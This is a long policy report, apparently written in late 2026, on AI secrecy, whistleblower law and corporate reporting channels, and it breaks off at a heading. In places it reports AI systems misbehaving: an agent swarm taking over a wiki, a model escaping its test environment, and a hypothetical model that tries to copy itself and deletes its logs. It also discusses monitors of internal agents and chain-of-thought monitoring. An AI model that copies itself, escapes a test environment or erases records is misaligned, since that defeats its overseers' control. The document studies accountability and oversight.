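A second incident fits the idea of deliberate concealment better. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' complaint was about executives. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company accepted it needed to disclose more,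 but said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It had a point about the standard, but it didn't need one to tell the site's owners what its agents had done.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, makes a general case against this kind of secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

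He starts from a forecast that somebody may well train such a system before 2030. Readers who think it is decades away can set the whole argument aside for now, although weaker versions apply to any dangerous system.

He then predicts that the developer's leaders will hide it. In April 2025 he guessed that a major new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the delay to grow, because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. So far the evidence is mixed. Delaney and colleagues think the private period has become shorter since GPT-4, and Mythos Preview's six weeks are well below his range. But much of that is due to commercial pressure to release a product, which would be weaker for a company that profited more from using a model than from selling it.

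Kokotajlo expects the leaders to tell the White House. If they left the president out and an employee reported them, he might stop the project. If they brought him in early and asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would probably see the same employee as a traitor. The people with the most power to stop the system would then be helping to hide it from Congress, the courts and everyone else.

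Secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely end up wrongly believing that the system had the goals they intended. His main reason is that some faults would lead a system to hide them, and a few people in a hurry would be unlikely to find every such fault. This is the strongest part of his argument because it doesn't require anyone to be wicked, but it assumes that outsiders would find faults that insiders miss. The West Virginia tests support that assumption for cars, and it seems likely to hold for AI if outsiders get real access.

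He adds that if the system did work as intended, the same few people would have extraordinary power. They might use that power to protect themselves from punishment for their earlier recklessness, even if they began with good intentions.

The argument also assumes that openness wouldn't do too much harm. Kokotajlo used to think it would, because rivals would speed up. He now thinks they are already moving about as fast as they can, and that Chinese intelligence would learn the main facts anyway, just as Soviet intelligence learned about the atomic bomb.

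He wants companies to publish the capabilities of their best internal models and their argument that those models are safe, and to let staff criticise that argument in public without approval. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, but he doesn't propose publishing the weights. He says he is less confident in these particular policies than in the argument for them.

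A reader replying to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* disputes the premise about power. The reader argues that whoever chooses the system's goals will hold the power, and that publicity would merely prompt the US government to take that choice away from the company. The reader adds that there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into a set of goals. This may be right, but it doesn't answer the point about safety, because a researcher with no influence over a model's goals can still discover that it lies.

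### The case for secrecy

Part of the case for secrecy is the risk of theft. Kokotajlo's plan avoids most of this risk because users of a monitored model don't receive its weights or the methods behind it. But the 10,000 researchers in his plan would still need accounts, which outsiders could misuse as they did with Mythos Preview.

Some capabilities are also dangerous to share, such as Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 researchers wanted to misuse such a model, ten people could try, and a monitor would have to catch all of them. A smaller group would be much easier to vet.

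The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the best-known analysis of how openness affects competition between AI developers. He thought openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its effect around the arrival of advanced AI would depend on what a developer was open about. Sharing code, science and possibly information about capabilities could bring competitors so close together that none could delay for safety without losing its place in the race. A developer that is 12 months ahead, for example, can spend four months on testing and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to two months, it would lose the race by running the same tests. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals, which helps rivals much less.

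Kokotajlo and Bostrom agree more than their conclusions suggest. A published safety argument, and staff who are free to criticise it, would pass Bostrom's test fairly easily. They disagree mainly about publishing capabilities. Charnock and colleagues also worry that rivals might react if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research. The news would change little if rivals are already going as fast as their chips and money allow, but it could do harm if they are holding something back and respond by speeding up. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much they have in reserve, but competitors already largely know the general direction of research, so a broad summary of capabilities would probably do only modest damage.

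### Telling a few trusted outsiders

A developer could instead open its internal systems to a few outsiders who keep its secrets. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that confidential scrutiny is practical.

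This arrangement answers most of the objections about theft and dangerous knowledge, because a company can vet a dozen evaluators far more carefully than 10,000. It also helps find some of the faults that a small internal team would miss. But the company can stop inviting the evaluators. The West Virginia researchers chose which roads to drive on, and VW could not prepare the cars. An evaluation limited to the models and logs that a developer selects is more like the official laboratory test.

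They also need someone to tell who has the power to act. METR can publish a worrying report, within whatever limits it has agreed to, but it can't halt a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses this problem for a hypothetical project run by the US government, where secrecy would be tightest. It proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Staff would also have a formal channel for dissent that had to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative would speak for anyone who wished to remain anonymous.

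Her model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an inbox to the Australian prime minister's office, and CRITIC-style rules could plausibly have made that much shorter.

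Trusted outsiders are less of a safeguard against concentrated power, because they can help keep the secret, like the president in Kokotajlo's scenario. It would help to choose them from institutions that don't answer to the same person, such as a regulator in Brussels, another in Sacramento, and a private evaluator. For a model with dangerous capabilities, giving such a group access seems a better default than telling no one or allowing mass access, provided that the outsiders choose what to test and at least one of them can order a halt.

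### What if AI does the work of potential whistleblowers?

Kokotajlo notes that advanced AI would let a company do research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. Forethought's argument about secret loyalties relies on the same idea. With fewer employees, there are fewer people who could object in a meeting, leave a clue in an email or depart from a script.

Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. If a gain like that let a developer run a project with 10 people instead of 40, the chance that one of them told an outsider within nine years would fall from 30% to about 9%, at the rate used above for VW. But the developer might instead keep all 40 and attempt four times as much, and then as many people as before could know each secret. The risk of a leak depends on how many people understand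 the fact the developer wants to hide, which productivity figures don't measure.

VW's history also suggests that human staff are a weaker safeguard than this argument assumes. Its engineers understood the software and many disliked it, yet they kept improving it. Several objections were raised, but they changed nothing. Without these engineers, the only important loss would have been one disclosure.

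Automation can make concealment harder in one respect, because an AI agent's work usually leaves a record, whereas engineers can agree on something in conversation. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach from such records almost two months later. But a company could switch off or delete its agents' logs, much as VW's lawyer advised staff at one meeting to keep new data on USB sticks. A rule requiring developers to preserve these logs and let an outsider read them would replace some of what the missing employees might have disclosed.

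The AI itself could also refuse to help or could report its operators. Kokotajlo writes that a secret project would have to decide whether a model should tell the public or the government if its operators appear corrupt. A model that did so could expose wrongdoing that no human had seen. It could also be mistaken, or a rival could trick it into revealing secrets with a forged story of misconduct. The leaders it might report would also decide how to train it.

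### Insiders as treaty inspectors

Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on staff to disclose what their own government wants to hide. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. Each could look for the other's data centres by satellite, but the images wouldn't show what the chips inside are doing, which someone who works there may know.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes two ways to find out from staff whether a system is being hidden. Whistleblowers would get protection, such as guaranteed asylum, and a way to make contact that could withstand intense state surveillance. International inspectors would also interview AI personnel on neutral ground, with their safety guaranteed. The paper rates both methods as highly feasible and estimates that countries could have them ready within a year, sooner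 than some of the technical methods it considers.

That estimate seems optimistic for the countries where whistleblowers would matter most. A scientist who defects may leave a family behind, and his government can call him a spy with some justification, since he knows training methods as well as treaty violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty centred on the United States and China, warns that a further agreement may be needed before punishment for AI whistleblowing counts as persecution in asylum claims. Routine interviews have the advantage that if inspectors speak to everybody at a site, the one person who tells them something doesn't stand out.

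*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats whistleblowing as one of six layers of checks, alongside devices on the chips and monitoring of the networks between them. It focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Personnel checks suit these best because the projects need many workers. The paper says the same checks are unlikely to be robust for smaller uses of AI, because a government needs only a few people and can choose the most loyal.

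Automation could extend that weakness to the large projects by shrinking their staff. Suppose each worker at a secret data centre has a 1% chance per year of telling the inspectors. With 500 workers who understand what they are doing, at least one will almost certainly talk within a year. With 20, the chance is about 18%. A treaty that relied on insiders today would therefore have to rely more on the devices on the chips as staff numbers fell.

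## What legal protection has an employee who discloses a danger?

An American AI developer can often legally fire an employee for reporting a danger. Whistleblower law in the United States mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a patchwork of statutes. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets federal employees report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover private companies. Federal protection for private-sector workers usually applies to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and doesn't cover most warnings about AI safety. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations,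 with New York as the exception.

Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and had told a government body. Running a risky test isn't obviously illegal, so it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing that employee.

All these statutes deal with retaliation, meaning dismissal or other punishment of a worker for a disclosure. Whether the company can sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement is a separate matter. The federal trade-secret immunity helps with some such lawsuits, but it doesn't protect her from dismissal, and it also requires a suspected violation of law.

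Legislators have a reason for tying protection to illegality. A court can check whether a company broke a rule, but people disagree about what is dangerous, and a company might struggle to dismiss an employee who performs badly but once raised an alarm. Still, federal agencies have worked for decades under a broader standard that also protects disclosures of danger, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, the courts have not made government employees wait for a catastrophe before they speak up. The same standard would probably work for a private laboratory.

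| Law or bill | What a protected report has to concern | Main limit for an AI company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Most state whistleblower laws | A violation of law | A dangerous model may break no law |
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Illegality, waste, corruption, or a substantial and specific danger | Covers only government employees |
| California's SB 53, on safety disclosures | A risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage | Smaller dangers fall short |
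| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Weak security, a violation of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress has not passed it |

### California's threshold

California has gone further than most states. In June 2025, a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended clear whistleblower protections as one way to find out what companies don't publish, including how they test models before release. It took no position on any particular bill. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains protections for AI staff.

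Sayidali and colleagues say that SB 53 protects a safety disclosure only if the risk is catastrophic, as defined by the thresholds in the table above. A fault that would probably kill 20 people or do $300 million of damage falls below those thresholds. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to report an incident that had killed ten people. If both laws applied, the company would have to report the 20 deaths to the government afterwards, but SB 53's rule for safety disclosures wouldn't protect an employee who had warned of them in advance.

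The high bar keeps ordinary arguments about product quality out of court. But the employee has to judge before she speaks whether a danger meets it, and nobody has good statistics for a kind of accident that has never happened. In the invented Halden case, Ines can't tell from the six trials in which the model tried to copy itself how many people might die. She and many safety researchers could describe how this could end in a catastrophe, but a judge might find that speculative.

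### Turning a danger into a violation

An employee can sometimes avoid this difficulty by finding a rule that the company broke while handling the danger. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Halden promises in its framework to report every attempt by a model to escape oversight, leaving out the six trials probably breaks the law. Ines could report that violation without showing that anybody might die. If the framework is vague about such results, she loses this argument. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder for both regulators and staff to enforce.

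The EU's Whistleblower Directive also ties protection to illegality. It covers people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. But the AI Act regulates more of a developer's conduct than American law does. For example, if officials had asked Halden about its tests and the reply left out the six trials, the omission could be a breach regardless of how dangerous the model was. Ines could report it through the Commission's whistleblower tool. The directive would protect her much less if she worked in San Francisco, since a European rule can't easily stop an American employer from dismissing an American employee.

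In the United States, consumer-protection law may serve a similar purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies for possible violations of that law. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and safeguards, and for their marketing materials. An engineer who knew that a company's advertising contradicted its test results could allege a violation to an agency that was already looking into the issue.

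Securities law offers more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, both protect people who report certain kinds of financial misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also pay them a reward. These laws matter more to AI staff as their employers sell shares to the public. Anthropic, for example, published the registration document for its share offering on 26 October 2026. If a company hid a safety test from investors, that could, in principle, fall under these laws.

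That argument might fail if the company has already given investors a broad warning. Anthropic's document, for example, warns them that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that has given such a warning can say that it misled nobody, and an employee would have to show that one particular result made the general warning misleading.

A third federal statute, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests that the Act might apply to "AI washing", where a company exaggerates what its AI does. A developer that used a safety claim it knew was false to sell a model to a federal agency might also be liable.

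These arguments all depend on a broken rule or a misleading statement, so they are weakest against a company that has promised little and kept quiet. An engineer who relies on them also has to work out a legal theory, probably with a lawyer, before she can safely tell anyone that a model frightens her. Sayidali and colleagues think she should be protected without having to do this.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

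A California case depends on much the same reasoning. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in state court, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about the risks of AI.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) sets out Kim's allegations. Kim says that he tried to put guardrails on the development of Grok and that Elon Musk expected the company to do proper safety testing. By his account, his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions and rejected the safety measures. Kim says that Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. He accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages.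 Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

In his complaint, Kim describes Grok as dangerous and also alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers presumably chose those words because California's general employment law is much more useful to somebody who reported illegality than to somebody who reported only danger. SB 53 was probably no help to him, because Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, at the end of the month in which Kim lost his job.

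The wording also creates a problem, because a prediction that a company will break the law is weaker than a report that it has. Kim's case would be easier if he had told his supervisor about a specific unlawful output, and harder if he had spoken only about risks to humanity in general. He would not need to predict a violation if the law covered substantial dangers, but he would still have to show that the danger was specific.

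He would also have to prove why Ba fired him. Being dismissed just before a safety presentation looks suspicious and supports his account, but timing alone rarely settles the matter, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that announced his appointment a week before he sued. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when the suit was bound to attract attention. An outsider can't tell from these facts whether his claims are true.

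A dismissal at OpenAI raises the same difficulty. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation in such a case is nearly impossible to prove, and that this discourages everyone who still works there. That seems right even if OpenAI's explanation is true, because her former colleagues can't check it either.

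### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he was worried that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The main provisions below come from summaries by Legal 500, Sayidali and colleagues, and Legisletter (*S. 1792*).

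| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees of AI companies and, according to Legal 500, independent contractors |
| "AI security vulnerability" | Protect reports of lapses that could let somebody steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it |
| "AI violation" | Protect reports of a breach of federal law on AI, or of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
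| Certainty | Require only a reasonable belief, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection |
| Recipients | Protect disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own employer |
| Remedy | Give a worker who suffers retaliation their job back and double back pay |
| Deadline | Allow six years to file a claim |
| Arbitration | Stop companies from relying on clauses, signed before any dispute, that send it to a private arbitrator |
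| Reward | Offer none |

The summaries differ on whether contractors are protected. Legal 500 includes them, while Sayidali and colleagues treat their protection as an improvement in a later version of the text. This matters because developers give contractors access to sensitive systems, as Anthropic did before outsiders got into Mythos Preview.

The part about security vulnerabilities would protect employees who want secrets kept better. Under a law like this, Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about Chinese infiltration would probably have been a protected internal report. He claims that OpenAI fired him partly because of the memo, which the company denies. If he could have proved that claim, he would have had a case. The law would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers, because they were neither officials nor his employer.

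#### Would the remedy be large enough?

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but say it doesn't yet deal with every pressure that keeps AI staff quiet. One such pressure is the money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

Whether double back pay would cover a fired employee's losses depends largely on whether a court counts equity as pay. OpenAI gave Abdulrahman Alfozan a $385,000 salary and a $2.2 million equity grant. If an engineer with the same salary and grant, vesting evenly over four years, were fired and won her case a year later, she would have lost $385,000 in salary and $550,000 in equity, or $935,000 in total. Doubling only her salary would give her $770,000, which is less than she lost. Doubling both would give her $1.87 million. She would also have had to live without an income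 in the meantime and worry about whether another developer would hire her.

A reward could make up for some of this. The SEC's programme offers one for reports of securities fraud, and a large payment might persuade an engineer to report a danger even if they expect never to work in the industry again. But an agency can pay rewards for fraud reports out of the fines it collects, while a warning that prevents an accident may bring in no money. A reward might also tempt people to submit weak reports or to wait until a small problem had become an expensive one. Protection without a reward seems a reasonable first step, as long as the compensation covers people's actual losses.

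#### Objections to the bill

Companies could reasonably complain that "substantial and specific danger" is vague when applied to AI. Serious researchers disagree about whether the most capable models are dangerous at all, and an employee could reasonably believe almost anything that a respected scientist has said in public. The requirement that the danger be "specific" partly addresses this, because it would exclude a general conviction that the industry is reckless but might cover a test in which a model deleted the record of its actions.

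The security objection is that a report of weak security also tells its readers how to exploit it. If an engineer tells a congressional office that anyone with a stolen password can reach the weights, everyone who handles the letter knows it too. The bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made to a short list of recipients, so it wouldn't protect somebody who posted the same description online. Some risk remains, because the summaries mention no requirement that officials who receive a report store it securely. There is a strong case for adding one, since it would place no burden on whistleblowers.

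Legal protection might also have less effect on a particular release than its supporters hope. Three people at Halden know about the six trials, and in an earlier illustration each had a 10% chance per year of telling an official. If a good law tripled that to 30%, the chance that an official hears within a year would rise from 27% to 66%, but the chance that one hears in the nine days before the release would rise only from just under 1% to about 3%. A law like this would help officials catch a problem with a model that stays in use, but it would rarely give them time to stop a launch.

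### What has happened to the bill?

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, but by June 2026 the committee had taken no recorded action. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

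Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had almost lost its chance to pass AI legislation before the November elections. Late that month, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote. Any senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains in its coverage of a different bill. Grassley's attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

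Democrats won both chambers in the elections and take control in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so unless the protections pass in the last weeks of the session, Grassley or another member will have to reintroduce them. Three of the original sponsors are Democrats, so the proposal has a fair chance of surviving the change of majority. In early December, Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and much of the debate over technology in that bill concerned exports of AI chips to China.

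Other federal proposals could weaken the protection that states provide. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that appeared in June, contained whistleblower protections but would also have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for three years at a time. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, then divided it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the plan would make the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. The leaked version of Anthropic's draft bill would also override SB 53.

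Replacing state rules with federal ones could help staff, since an engineer's protection would no longer depend on where she works. But if Congress overrode state law before it passed federal whistleblower protections, employees in California could have less protection than they do now. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan has been rewriting her bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. That would largely solve the problem if courts could easily tell which law was weaker. But one law might set a lower threshold for protection while the other offers better compensation, and an employee might disagree with the court about which is weaker.

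### Four people Ines could tell

Suppose Halden is an American company whose framework doesn't mention results like the six trials, so leaving them out of the safety report breaks no law. Ines honestly believes the model is dangerous and is thinking of telling a regulator, a member of Congress, an outside evaluator or a journalist.

| Recipient | Protection from dismissal now | Under the federal bill | What the recipient could do |
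|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Doubtful, unless she can show a catastrophic risk | Probably | Ask for the logs and, with the right powers, restrict the model |
| Member of Congress | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if her belief is reasonable | Question the company in public and press for a subpoena |
| Outside evaluator | Little, unless Halden permits the conversation | Not among the recipients Legisletter lists | Understand the table, repeat the test, warn a regulator |
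| Journalist | Little | Not among the recipients Legisletter lists | Publish |

Ines would most naturally go to a regulator, because some regulators can do something about the model. Under existing law, she would have to argue that six attempts at self-copying amount to a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would need only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. Her evidence is specific, because it shows the same behaviour six times, with logs deleted in four of them. Her manager's theory that the test was faulty wouldn't defeat her claim, because her belief could be reasonable even if she were wrong about the cause. The bill's text would determine which agencies count. The Justice Department is on the list, and the National Whistleblower Center expects the bill to bring early warnings to "appropriate government officials" more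 generally.

A member of Congress can't order Halden to do anything, but can make it very uncomfortable. Democrats have signalled that from January they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence community. Someone there could probably understand Ines's table, but she might worry that a question to the wrong industry contact could get back to Halden.

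An outside evaluator would understand the result best. In September 2026, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising independent external auditors. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for evaluators, but these would not protect an employee who talks to one. Ines's protection therefore depends mostly on Halden's own arrangements. If its contract with an evaluator lets staff speak freely, she can hand over the table without breaking any promise. If she takes it to an evaluator Halden has never hired, she is giving confidential information to a private organisation, and neither current law nor the federal bill offers her much protection.

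Going to a journalist carries the most legal risk but may be the most effective choice. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity within days of Vox's reports, and Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage because Kokotajlo had very little legal protection. But Vox had documents that any reader could understand. A table of 200 trials needs explaining, and Halden would immediately reply that the test was faulty.

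Ines would find it difficult to stay anonymous, whomever she told, because only three people know about the six trials. A manager who wanted to punish someone could act on a guess. Anonymity could also weaken a later retaliation claim, because she would have to show that Halden dismissed her for the disclosure, and Halden could answer that it never knew who made it. A worker who puts her name to a report gives up anonymity but has a dated record that her employer knew.

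If Ines can go to only one recipient, a regulator with power over the model seems the best choice, with a member of Congress the best alternative if the regulator does nothing. Both can keep the exact prompts out of public view, and both would be much safer choices if the federal bill passed. Neither is likely to act within nine days. If she is convinced that the release itself is the danger, only the journalist could plausibly make the result public in time, but the law would protect her least if she went to the journalist.

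## How do companies' own reporting channels work, and when do staff go outside them?

Ines could also report the six trials to someone above her manager at Halden. Large companies usually have a reporting channel, a set way for staff to raise a concern with someone other than their boss. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous one. Staff can use a good channel to warn people with the power to delay a release without revealing anything to a competitor, but if the channel is bad, the company mostly learns which employees are unhappy.

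### From the report to the reply

A report goes through roughly six stages.

1. The employee checks whether she may use the channel. SB 53 guarantees it only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines qualifies as a tester, but an engineer who came across her table by chance might not. A company can choose to admit everyone, including contractors.
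2. Somebody receives the report. This is usually a compliance officer, a company lawyer or an outside firm that runs a hotline.
3. The recipient protects her identity. A typical web form gives her a case number and a password, so she can answer follow-up questions without giving her name.
4. An investigator with no stake in the complaint reads the logs, interviews people and decides whether she is right.
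5. The board hears about it. Under SB 53 the company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.
6. The employee gets an answer. SB 53 requires a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

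Halden could meet all these deadlines and still release the model before anyone had acted. If it briefs its directors once a quarter, a briefing has only about a 10% chance of falling in the nine days before the release. Ines's first monthly update might arrive three weeks after the release. The channel would need a separate rule for urgent reports, for example that a director must be told within a day about any claim that a model has tried to escape control.

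So few people know about the six trials that an investigator who showed the table to the employee's manager would almost identify her as the source. The investigator would protect her better by asking for the logs of every test before the release and finding the six trials among them.

Reporting a concern to the top of a company can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing his memo about Chinese espionage with the board, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. If that is accurate, he could reach the board, but not without annoying his managers.

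### What the companies publish

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only one of seven leading developers, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI published the policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was clearer about who receives reports. Staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, if they suspected that the company was breaking it. Anthropic promised a separate route to one or more board members for reports about that officer. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial cases. But the process covered only breaches of the policy, not dangers that the policy didn't mention.

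Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct, which tell staff where to report violations and forbid retaliation. Google DeepMind's researchers can use Google's helpline, but the code covers the whole corporation and doesn't specify who would assess a warning about a model. The index found no published policy at xAI. That August, the company's risk-management framework noted that staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

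SB 53 should now require all five companies to have a reporting channel, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's rules. Publishing the rules would at least let staff compare employers before signing a contract. Publishing how many reports arrived, how long replies took and how many reports changed a decision would be even more useful, because a company can have excellent rules and ignore them.

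### Do staff trust the channels?

A reporting channel is useless if staff don't know about it or expect punishment for using it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders with concerns, has surveyed insiders about this. An outside group running such a survey has no staff list from which to draw people at random, so it hears only from those who choose to answer, a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

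Suppose 100 people answer an outside survey and 60 of them distrust their company's reporting channel. If distrustful employees are three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share of distrustful staff is 33%. If fear makes them a third as likely to respond, it is 82%. Nobody knows which way the bias runs, so an outside survey is more useful for learning what worries staff than for measuring how many are worried.

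A company could survey all its staff, but employees who distrust its hotline may also distrust its survey, even an anonymous one. An independent firm that had the full staff list and reported only totals would probably get the most honest answers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers often deal with outsiders as part of their job, so they can get into trouble over an outside contact without meaning to blow the whistle. OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026 may be an example, though the two sides disagree about the reasons.

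Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to look into it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) describes these roles in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

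#### The argument over readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something its operators wouldn't want. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models, and Wang was a co-author.

In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board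 member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Greenblatt was also working on the Hugging Face case, because METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack, and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

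#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak.

Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

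OpenAI told the news agency AFP the same day that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The researchers say that they were never told in writing which information this was, and that each heard a different reason for being fired. Korbak was told that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

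#### The letter and the reply

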